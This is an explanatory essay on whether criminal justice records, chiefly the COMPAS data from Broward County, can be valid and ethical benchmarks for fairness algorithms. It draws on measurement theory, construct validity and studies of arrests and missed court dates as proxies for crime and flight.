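# Can benchmarks for criminal justice be valid and ethical?

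## The question, and how a court dataset became a test for software

Courts, jails and probation services across the United States use statistical tools to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Computer scientists also use the records behind these tools to test prediction software, especially methods meant to make such software fair. The best-known dataset of this kind covers people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

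In *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), eight researchers and practitioners from computer science, the study of risk assessment and civil liberties work argued that the court dataset was poorly suited to use as a benchmark. They also asked whether benchmarks for a system like criminal justice "can exist in a beneficial and ethical way". These are separate requirements, because a benchmark might be useless without being unethical, or might measure exactly what its makers intended and still be something researchers ought not to build.

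### Instruments, benchmarks, validation studies and field trials

A risk assessment instrument is a checklist or model that turns facts about a person into a score for the likelihood of a future event. Its developers usually search past records for factors associated with the event, such as age, earlier arrests or employment, then weight each factor by the strength of the association and add them up. Hundreds of these instruments exist, and officials consult them in decisions from bail to parole. COMPAS, a commercial instrument from Northpointe (now Equivant), gives each person a score from 1 to 10.

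*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as its shared way of comparing methods on a task. The metric reduces a method's performance over the whole dataset to a single number, so anyone can rank the methods. Modern benchmarking took shape in the 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored work on speech recognition and machine translation under what became known as the Common Task Framework. Everyone received the same public training data, tried to predict the same labels (the recorded outcomes that count as right answers) and submitted their predictions to a scoring referee. Researchers who had seen updated results twice a year could now run a test every hour. Raji and colleagues object to treating a dataset as if it represented something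 much broader than it contains, though they do not deny that benchmarks are useful.

A validation study checks one instrument's scores against what happened to people in the place where officials use it or plan to, and does not rank instruments. A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), for instance, compared scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial instrument, for arrests between January 2016 and January 2020 with the rates at which released people missed court or were linked to new crimes, violent or otherwise. California requires each pretrial agency that uses such a tool to validate it regularly, as Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023) explains. Yolo County, also in California, warns that instruments predict less well as people, laws, agency policies and supervision change from one jurisdiction to the next. Validation can also be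 slow because, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, an agency that adopts an instrument from elsewhere may have no suitable historical data and must then gather it as people come through the system.

Even a well-validated tool may have no effect on decisions. Accuracy figures computed beforehand can't show whether people will follow its suggestions, so researchers need a field trial, which compares decisions made with and without the tool in a working court or agency. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a field trial in employment services. Researchers randomised which caseworkers could see a tool's suggestion of the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions.

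Benchmarks, validation studies and field trials are all tests, and what they test here is a socio-technical system, meaning one whose results depend on people, rules and institutions as well as technology. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces the study of such systems to research in the 1950s on the social upheaval that followed the mechanisation of coal mining. A bail hearing that uses a risk score is a modern example. What happens to the defendant depends on the score, the judge, the local release rules and whether the defendant can pay.

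### From an investigation to a benchmark

The Broward County records became public through *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters chose Broward because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them scores for 18,610 people in response to a records request. The reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial.

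ProPublica then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. It checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75 percent. It used the sheriff's classification of race and, for most of the analysis, defined "recidivism" as a new arrest within two years. Its main finding, which Northpointe disputes, was that Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. ProPublica posted the full data publicly.

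The journalists had tested one instrument on the people of the county that used it, so their work was a kind of outside validation study. Computer scientists then used the data for another purpose, as Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* also describes. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, called it perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found that 81 of 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 used the COMPAS data. Only Adult, an extract from a 1994 US census survey that researchers use to predict income, appeared more often, in 118 articles.

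*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) is a recent example of this reuse. It keeps the 5,278 Black and white defendants who pass ProPublica's filters and gives its models seven facts about each: age, sex, number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences and the degree of the charge. The models must predict recidivism within two years. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is right for 67.05 percent of the people in the test set, and a simple decision tree for 67.00 percent. The fairness metric is the gap between the two racial groups in the share of people a model predicts will reoffend, which is roughly 24 percentage points for the tree and 26 for logistic regression. The data were first used to check the COMPAS score, but this paper uses them to compare algorithms and leaves the score out.

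Bao and colleagues attribute the dataset's popularity to publishing practices at computer science conferences. Authors often add experiments late, sometimes during a rebuttal period of less than a week, and choose data that are free, describe people and include demographic labels. The COMPAS data met all three conditions and were already well known from *Machine Bias*. Once a prominent paper had used them, later papers repeated the experiment to show an improvement, reviewers came to expect the comparison, and authors who left it out risked rejection. Fabris and colleagues give two more reasons. The rate of recorded recidivism differs between racial groups, which gives fairness methods a disparity to correct, and using a familiar dataset reassures readers that the authors did not make up data to suit their algorithm.

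These incentives persisted after the criticism. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found COMPAS in 166 publications, 51 percent of its sample. It mentions the objections of Bao and colleagues but still advises researchers who want an easy comparison with existing work to consider at least Adult and COMPAS. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found COMPAS in 30 of 95 studies. The surveys cover different literatures, so their figures show that use has continued but not whether it is rising or falling. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) says that COMPAS and its other test datasets "comprehensively represent real-world scenarios". *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses COMPAS to compare language models with older methods of reducing bias.

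*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) offers a more careful defence of using the COMPAS data. It reviews the concerns of Bao and colleagues and concedes that the data offer no reliable ground truth, but uses them anyway because the method it improves on was published with results on the same data. It presents the outcome "only as a technical comparison". If a benchmark result is a claim only about algorithms, not courts, most of the objections do not apply to it.

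In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models, applying seven fairness methods and a plain baseline to 136 combinations of a dataset and a sensitive attribute such as race or age. The methods' rankings varied considerably across combinations, and none was consistently best. Outperforming other methods on the COMPAS data is therefore weak evidence that a method will do so on another dataset, let alone in a courtroom.

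### Why a method may not carry over

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces the habit of treating one dataset as a stand-in for many problems to abstraction, a basic method in computer science. Students learn in their first programming course to describe a system by its inputs and outputs, and to ignore how it works inside and where the inputs came from. Machine learning researchers group problems in a similar way. Predicting a new arrest, a loan default or a bad hire means assigning people to one of two classes, so an algorithm that improves on one of these problems looks like an improvement for all of them.

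Selbst and colleagues think that this fails for fairness. They argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and not of the software within them alone. They call the mistaken assumption that a solution built for one social setting will work in another the Portability Trap. For example, when a résumé screen wrongly lets a weak candidate through, the employer does a little extra work at the interview, but when a court's tool wrongly marks someone as dangerous, that person may stay locked up. The same formula for balancing false positives against false negatives can therefore be sensible in hiring and indefensible in court.

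The trap also arises when a model moves from one court to another, since local concerns about fairness differ. Statisticians have techniques for adapting a model to a new population, but these treat a change of setting as a change in how often each combination of facts and outcomes occurs. Selbst and colleagues consider this an inadequate description of how two social contexts differ. Their four other traps are leaving out the people who act on a model's output, reducing fairness to a formula, overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour around it, and assuming that the solution must be technical.

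This argument is conceptual, without experiments. It shows that a claim of portability needs support, not that portability is impossible. The Public Safety Assessment is a useful test. Its developers drew on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions so that it would suit many populations, but Advancing Pretrial's *Why It Matters* still treats its performance in any single jurisdiction as a matter for research, and local adjustment as a possible improvement. Some predictive value may well carry over to a new jurisdiction, but finding out how much requires a local check.

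### Five premises

Bao and colleagues' case can be reconstructed from five premises, although they do not present it as a numbered proof. The fifth premise draws more on Selbst and colleagues.

In any benchmark, predicting the labels well is valuable only if the labels capture the construct, the thing people want to know about but cannot observe directly. In pretrial detention, the outcomes that chiefly matter in law are flight and violent crime, but the usual COMPAS label is a new arrest, which may be for a misdemeanour.

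The next premise, which is particular to criminal justice, is that institutions produce the record. Someone who doubts a transcript in a speech recognition benchmark can play the recording again, but there is no equivalent way to check for crimes that went unreported. The data contain what police noticed, prosecutors charged and clerks typed in, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the difference affects the labels the benchmark treats as correct. Bao and colleagues stress that there is no independent measure of crime that could be used to correct them.

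A score's effect also depends on discretion, the freedom of officials to choose among lawful actions. Selbst and colleagues imagine a tool whose makers guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court applies certain thresholds. Even if the software stays the same, a judge who follows the tool only some of the time voids the guarantee, and one who departs from it more readily for some kinds of defendant may reverse the intended effect.

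Choosing a fairness metric also means choosing between contested values, because different formulas express different ideas of equal treatment and often no model can satisfy them all. Bao and colleagues argue that the choice of task involves values too. A model built to reduce crime risk favours incapacitation (preventing crime by confining people) over other aims such as rehabilitation. Researchers who copy an earlier experiment adopt these choices, perhaps without realising it.

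Finally, benchmarking affects people who have little say in it. ProPublica got its data from public agencies, not from the defendants, and Fabris and colleagues point out that the files contain obvious identifiers that make it trivial to re-identify someone. Selbst and colleagues observe that people affected by a technology usually have little say in which definition of fairness prevails. Of the five premises, this one needs the most support, because publishing benchmark results does not itself detain anyone. Apart from the loss of privacy, any harm would come through the tools, policies or public arguments that a paper influences.

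### Three conclusions

How strong a conclusion the premises support depends on how many of them hold, and how firmly. The weakest conclusion is that existing benchmarks fail, in the sense that good results on the COMPAS data do not show that a method would be accurate or fair in a court. This requires only a mismatch between the labels and what matters, along with evidence about particular datasets, so a better dataset could avoid the problem.

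A stronger conclusion is that no benchmark can work across places. This would be true only if institutions and the use of discretion varied so much that any fixed dataset lost its meaning elsewhere. Flaws in how ProPublica assembled its files would not be enough to support it. The conclusion would not rule out validation studies and field trials, because they are tied to a place. A benchmark whose rankings reliably predicted performance in new counties would refute the claim.

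The strongest claim is that no benchmark for criminal justice is permissible, however well it measures. It rests on the premises about values and voice, so proof of accuracy would not refute it.

Bao and colleagues draw the mildest conclusion but apply it broadly. They advise against using any criminal justice dataset, not only COMPAS, as a generic test for new fairness methods. Much of their reasoning points towards the claim that a benchmark can't carry over from one place to another, because they stress how much laws, practices and data collection vary. But they don't make that claim, and they leave open whether benchmarks for such systems can exist at all. Nor do they claim that all such benchmarks are impermissible, and they say explicitly that they are not asking researchers to avoid criminal justice data or quantitative methods altogether. They criticize papers that use the data to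 promote a method, not papers that study it to learn about the courts.

Two of the eight have since done local measurement. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, tested the instrument for a single county. Two others, Angela Zhou and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, are among the many co-authors of the paper by Liu and colleagues, which comes closer to the claim about whether results carry over to other settings. One of its headings is "Benchmarking fails for ADS" (automated decision systems). Liu and colleagues argue that developers usually build a model for a different population, task or setting from the one where an agency will use it, so many agencies cannot rely on the reported performance to predict how well it will work for them. To address this practical problem, they propose treating a prediction as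 a change of policy and measuring its effects on decisions and the people affected.

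## What it takes for a score to be valid

The requirement that a benchmark's labels capture what people want to know comes from psychological testing. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. Two of its members explained the main result in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955).

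An employer may give applicants a block puzzle to predict how well they will do the job. If scores correlate with later job performance, the test has predictive validity, which is all the employer needs. A spelling test has content validity if its words are a fair sample of those pupils should know. Neither approach works for a quality such as anxiety, because no single later event or list of tasks fully defines it. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for such cases.

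Suppose, in an example from Cronbach and Meehl, that scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation is enough to show that the scores predict sweating, but the test might measure academic ambition rather than proneness to anxiety. To support the claim that it measures anxiety, a researcher would check whether the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, and whether they are unrelated to social class and career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relationships a nomological network. Similarly, a correlation is enough to show that COMPAS scores predict new arrests, but the claim that they measure risk to the public needs a network of evidence.

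### A property of the test or of the claim

Many textbooks define a valid test as one that measures what it is meant to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) defines a valid model in nearly the same words. On this view, validity is a property of the test, much as accuracy is a property of a kitchen scale.

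The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. This view now dominates the professional standards for testing. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane takes the same position and proposes writing out the argument that leads from a score to a decision, then looking for evidence for each step. The same score can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

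Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" is being used for two incompatible concerns: the evidence for what a score means and the justification for using it. For example, a score might accurately measure how dangerous people are, but a court might still be wrong to jail them based on that score.

The question of whether a criminal justice benchmark can be valid means something different under each view. If validity belongs to the test, the answer is yes or no, and someone could in principle certify a dataset once for everybody. If it belongs to the interpretation, nobody can answer the question until someone states a claim. The COMPAS data can support the claim that one algorithm predicted recorded arrests in Broward County better than another, but they give much less support to the claim that the better predictor would make the public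 safer. Under this second view, "no such benchmark can be valid" means that evidence could never support any claim worth making with one, which is much harder to show. Cizek's division also fits the question that Bao and colleagues asked, since they treated benefit and ethics as separate requirements.

### From an idea to a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this tradition to the study of fair algorithms. They distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number, and argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature arise from a mismatch between the two. Even measuring height takes assumptions, for instance about whether shoes count and what to do about someone who uses a wheelchair. They write each measurement as

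ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the person's true height, ĥₙ is the nth measurement and εₙ is its error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches h. But on dating websites men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would still give the wrong answer. Arrest records may have the same flaw. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

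A measure should also be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that rated a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A reliable measure can still be invalid, because it can be wrong in the same way every time.

Their clearest example of a mismatch comes from health care. To find the patients who most needed extra help, hospitals used models that predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Only 18 percent of the patients one such model selected were Black. Researchers found the fault by comparing predicted costs with data on patients' health, which the model had not used.

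*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but the levels also apply to the claim that a score measures risk to the public. The background concept is everything people might mean by public risk, from murder to vandalism. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, such as a violent offence against another person within six months of release. The measurement instrument is the set of procedures that produces the scores, including the questionnaire, the statistical model and the rules for matching court records. The measurements are the scores.

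Wallach and colleagues criticise machine learning researchers for going from a loose idea of what they want to measure to an instrument without first writing down a definition. A written definition lets people who can't read code object to it. For instance, a defence lawyer or a local resident could reasonably ask why the arrests that COMPAS is meant to predict include misdemeanors. Wallach and colleagues also hold that researchers must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, which is awkward for benchmarks because their makers want others to reuse them.

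### Evidence for a claim about public risk

Anyone who says a score measures risk to the public has to defend that claim in several ways. The weakest defense is face validity, which means only that the results look plausible. Coston and colleagues point out that passing this check proves little, though failing it counts against a measure. Their example of a failure is software that is supposed to predict criminality from photographs of faces.

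Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. A public risk score based on any new arrest includes false arrests and minor offences, and leaves out violence that never led to an arrest. Since people disagree about what public risk is, the developer must also say which meaning the score uses.

Convergent validity requires agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can be falsely reassuring. COMPAS would probably agree with other instruments built on arrests, but they would share its main weakness. Discriminant validity requires that the score not track something else, such as youth, poverty or the number of police in a neighbourhood. Some correlation is acceptable if the two things really are related.

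Predictive validity has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A risk score has predictive validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense if people with high scores are later arrested more often. Jacobs and Wallach also require the score to predict related facts that its developers did not build into it. Coston and colleagues describe such a check on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the chance that a child welfare agency will remove a child from home. Children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. A similar check on a public risk score would need a record of harm that did not come from the police or the courts.

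External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, places and times. A score that works for people released in Broward County in 2013 may not work for people judges there kept in jail, or for people in another state.

The last kind of evidence concerns the consequences of using the score. Jacobs and Wallach follow Messick in counting these as part of validity, and conclude that nobody should use a measurement if using it would compromise values people wish to uphold. They argue that COMPAS makes racist policing worse by treating arrests as crimes. On Cizek's view, this would be an objection to using the score but would not settle what the score means.

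### Questions to answer before building a model

Coston and colleagues turned these ideas into a protocol for agencies considering a predictive model. They worry that yes-or-no checklists encourage people to assume a model will be used, so their protocol starts with whether a model is appropriate at all. In five parts, respondents describe the decision, answer questions about construct validity, internal validity (whether there is a defensible causal link between the facts the model uses and the outcome) and external validity, and then weigh any weaknesses against expected benefits such as efficiency.

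The protocol centres on a thought experiment in which respondents imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, and write down what they would ask it. They then compare the outcome they would ask about with the outcomes in their data, and say for which people the two are likely to differ. At a child welfare hotline, staff might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Their records show only whether someone called the hotline again and, for families the agency investigated, whether it removed the child. People are more likely to report poor families and families of colour again, whatever the real risk to the child.

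In a bail hearing, the question for the oracle might be whether this person, if released, would flee or hurt someone. The available data show missed court dates and arrests, and only for people whom a judge released. The protocol helps because it requires a developer to write down the gap between the question and the data, but it can't be used to determine how large a gap is acceptable. Coston and colleagues present it as a sketch that still needs work with practitioners and affected communities, and they say that good answers to its questions would not by themselves justify using a model.

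### Does COMPAS measure more than youth?

Cronbach and Meehl noted that a test can correlate too strongly with something. Designers of children's intelligence tests look for items that older children answer better, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect because it would measure little else. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, raised a similar concern about COMPAS, because earlier research had found that models using only age and prior offences predict new arrests about as well as more complex ones. Coston tested whether COMPAS scores do more than pick out young defendants and, separately, whether they do more than pick out Black defendants.

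The method tests the null hypothesis that the score predicts whether someone is under 25 at least as well as it predicts a new arrest within two years. Rejecting this hypothesis would be evidence of discriminant validity. Failing to reject it is inconclusive, because the score may be at fault or the sample may be too small. Coston does not object to instruments that use age and only wants to know whether the score carries information about risk beyond age.

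COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so Coston converts them with a method called Platt scaling. Using data set aside for the purpose, this fits one curve that translates each score into a probability of arrest and another that translates it into a probability of being under 25. For every remaining person, Coston then calculates a loss for each prediction, which is a penalty that grows the further the probability is from the truth. The difference for person i is

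Δᵢ = Lᵢ(under 25) − Lᵢ(arrest)

and it is positive when the score did better at predicting arrest. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test orders these differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing results at least this favourable to the score if the null hypothesis were true. Testing age and race together gives two chances of a false success, so Coston applies Holm's correction, which requires the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05.

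The p-value was about 1 for age and 0.0255 for race, so Coston could not establish discriminant validity for either. The race result narrowly missed, and would have passed if Coston had tested race alone at the usual threshold. The method did establish discriminant validity for gender, but not for race, when applied to a model that predicts law school grades.

The age result may be less damning than it looks, because part of it may come from arithmetic. The test uses average squared error, which is easier to keep low for rare outcomes, even after calibration. Suppose that 20 percent of defendants are under 25 and 45 percent have a new arrest. After calibration, a score with no information would give everyone a 20 percent chance of being under 25 and a 45 percent chance of arrest. Its average squared error would be 0.16 for age and about 0.25 for arrest, so even a random score would seem to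 predict age better.

Coston's analysis also reports the AUC, which avoids this problem. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with an outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so random scores would give 0.5. For COMPAS scores, it was 0.70 for a new arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The scores therefore separate younger from older defendants almost as well as they separate people with and without a new arrest. This is a good reason to doubt that they measure risk to the public, although it doesn't show that they measure only youth. Even if the scores had separated people by arrest much better than by age or race, that wouldn't settle whether they measure risk to the public, because, as Coston stresses, arrest may be a poor proxy for crime.

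### Which problems are general

Many of these weaknesses also appear in benchmarks that have nothing to do with courts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks for large language models. They were selected from 46,114 conference articles by keyword, automated screening and manual review, and 29 experts coded them. Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five articles had a widely agreed definition. In 12.3 percent, all the test items came from data that were simply easy to get, and in another 27.0 percent, some of them did. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers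 agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations that would also suit a court dataset. They include defining the phenomenon to be measured, measuring only that phenomenon, sampling representatively, acknowledging the limits of reused data and justifying the claim to validity.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They expected benchmarks for the same concept to rank the models in a similar order, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For example, BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement need not mean that a concept was measured badly, because the concept may have several parts.

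Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from evidence like this that many benchmarks are largely useless. An article that reports no evidence of validity may still describe a valid benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade school maths problems, which they judge generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning.

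The narrow claim about maths problems in GSM8K is secure, and doubts begin only when people stretch it. With the COMPAS data, even a narrow claim about reoffending is insecure, because there is no independent record of crime like the separate data on illness that researchers had in the health care example. Some of this difficulty extends beyond the courts. Lenders see defaults only on loans they approved, as Coston and colleagues note, and child welfare agencies have similar gaps in their records. Criminal justice has these gaps too, but its labels also come from its own officials, and its errors can keep a person in jail.

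### Would any social measure pass?

A defender of court benchmarks might reply that psychology doesn't meet its own standard. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. If psychologists can keep using those measures, it seems unfair to reject a court dataset for the same problem.

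Schimmack draws the opposite lesson and calls for more rigorous tests. In any case, construct validity is "always a matter of degree", as Jacobs and Wallach write. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal justice risk tools, accepts that nobody can verify it absolutely and adds that validity matters more as the stakes rise. A questionnaire in a psychology experiment therefore needs less evidence of validity than a score used in a decision about jail. But nobody has said how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer, so developers can always say they have enough evidence while critics ask for more.

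Researchers who can't meet a demanding standard can also make a smaller claim, as *Beyond Incompatibility* did, but the result then matters less to courts.

The most hopeful argument for court benchmarks is Cronbach and Meehl's point that a measure can become better than the standard first used to check it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers later proved far better than touch because their readings fitted with other observations, such as the melting points of materials and the pressure of gases. A risk score that began with arrest records might improve on them in the same way. But it would need evidence of harm that does not depend on the police, just as the evidence that thermometers were better did not depend on touch.

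## Rearrest and missed court dates as stand-ins for crime and flight

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime or flee, but the usual labels record only new arrests or missed court dates. The harm from this substitution depends on how much the recorded events differ from actual crime and flight, and on whether they differ more for some people than for others.

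### From an offence to a label

A crime goes through several stages before it can become a label. Someone has to report it or an officer has to notice it, police have to find and arrest a suspect, a prosecutor has to file a charge, and a court may then convict. Cases drop out at every stage. *Requirement 1*, by Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profit groups, cites a government survey in which 52 percent of violent crimes between 2006 and 2010 never came to the attention of the police. The losses vary by crime and by race. Banks report nearly every robbery, and police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than white Americans, though both groups use the drug at similar rates.

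Many arrests also do not lead to a conviction. In New York State, about 50 percent of new felony cases and 37 percent of new misdemeanour cases against people awaiting trial ended in conviction, according to *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022), a report for the US National Institute of Corrections. Presumably only some of the people who were not convicted were guilty.

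Suppose that 30 percent of the people in each of two groups reoffend after release. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A but only 30 percent of those in group B, and they never arrest anyone by mistake. Out of 1,000 people in each group, 300 reoffend, but the records show 150 people with a new arrest in group A and 90 in group B, or 15 and 9 percent. In general,

recorded rate = reoffending rate × share of reoffenders arrested

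and court records contain only the left-hand side. A recorded rate of 15 percent could also come from a group in which 15 percent reoffend and police catch all of them.

Software that predicted rearrest perfectly would flag the 150 people in group A and the 90 in group B who are rearrested. It would be 100 percent accurate on the benchmark, with no false positives or false negatives in either group. But it would miss 150 of the 300 reoffenders in group A and 210 of the 300 in group B, and it would make group A look two-thirds more dangerous than group B when the two groups are equally dangerous.

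On the same benchmark, software that predicted reoffending perfectly would flag 300 people in each group, and the 150 in group A and 210 in group B whom police never caught would count as mistakes. It would score 85 percent accuracy for group A and 79 percent for group B, below the software that was right only about arrests. If police caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the recorded rates would still be too low, but the comparison between the groups would be correct.

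Giving a model more information can make the problem worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) describe two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on how much crime people commit, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, because heavier policing leads to more arrests for the same number of offences. That person is then less likely to offend again, but may be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but makes it worse at predicting crime.

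To test this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model used age and number of past arrests, and a second also used whether the arrest took place in a district with an unusually high number of arrests. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted the simulated crimes better when people from high-arrest districts were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and number of past arrests, while the second model did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to. Arrest records cannot show which assumption is true, and the second model would tend to score higher on a benchmark with rearrest labels either way. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) repeats this argument in its criticism of COMPAS.

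### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers try to avoid these problems by counting only arrests for violence. Police have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes, and the racial make-up of the people they arrest roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether these arrests are a reliable measure of violent offending.

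The researchers used the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police agencies send the FBI details of the crimes they know about, including those that never led to an arrest. The sample contained about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both of whom were recorded as either Black or white. For each type of crime, they calculated the share of incidents that ended in an arrest.

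| Type of crime | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

In these data, police were more likely to arrest a white offender than a Black one, the opposite of what critics of risk assessment often assume. The difference was large for robbery and assault.

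Most of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with white offenders, so the statewide gap is 20 percentage points. Detroit has a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

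Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police, often with reason, may be less willing to help them. Agencies may also record crimes differently.

Arrest rates differ more between Memphis and Nashville than between groups A and B in the example. An instrument built on rearrests from both cities would tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis relative to Nashville. The underestimate may not be proportional to the gap in arrest rates, because those rates are per offence, whereas a label describes a person, and someone who offends repeatedly gives the police several chances to make an arrest.

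The researchers also used a regression to test whether race still mattered after they controlled for factors such as weapons, injuries, time of day and police force size. White offenders were still more likely to be arrested for robbery or assault, though the association for assault was close to zero. The association also changed when the researchers gave more weight to other kinds of incident, and it reversed for simple assaults and rapes with Black victims. They concluded that a single estimate of the effect of race on arrest could be misleading.

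This study covers only crimes that police knew about, so it can't show how arrests relate to all violent crime. Some agencies also report incompletely, and the records count most Hispanic people as white. Still, the study shows that arrests are an uneven sample even of known violent crimes, and that the direction of the unevenness varies. Adjusting the labels on the assumption that police arrest too many Black offenders would make them less accurate for robbery in these states, although the same adjustment might improve labels for marijuana possession.

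Rearrests for violent crimes are also rare. Kennedy and colleagues cite a study of large urban counties in which police rearrested fewer than 2 percent of felony defendants for a violent crime before trial. A model that predicted no such rearrests would be more than 98 percent accurate.

### Missing court and fleeing

Courts usually know whether a defendant turned up, but missed court dates are a flawed stand-in for flight because people miss them for very different reasons. In *Defining Flight Risk*, Gouldin divides these people into three groups. Some leave the jurisdiction, which is flight in the ordinary sense. Others stay in the area but persistently hide from the court, which Gouldin calls local absconding. The rest miss a date in ways that are easier to prevent and disrupt the court less. Gouldin argues that the three groups call for different responses, but risk assessment instruments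 combine them into a single probability of "failure to appear", so someone with a high score may be about to leave the state or may have no reliable way to get to court.

Kennedy and colleagues list reasons for missing court that include transport, work, childcare, lost notices and forgetting. They report that 82 percent of missed appearances in North Carolina between 2015 and 2020 were in misdemeanour traffic cases. About one in five people with such a charge missed a court date, compared with one in twenty people facing a felony. A model trained on these records would treat a traffic charge as a sign of higher risk than a felony charge, although people facing a felony have more reason to flee. Part of the difference may come from judges' decisions about which felony defendants to release, since people held in jail can't flee.

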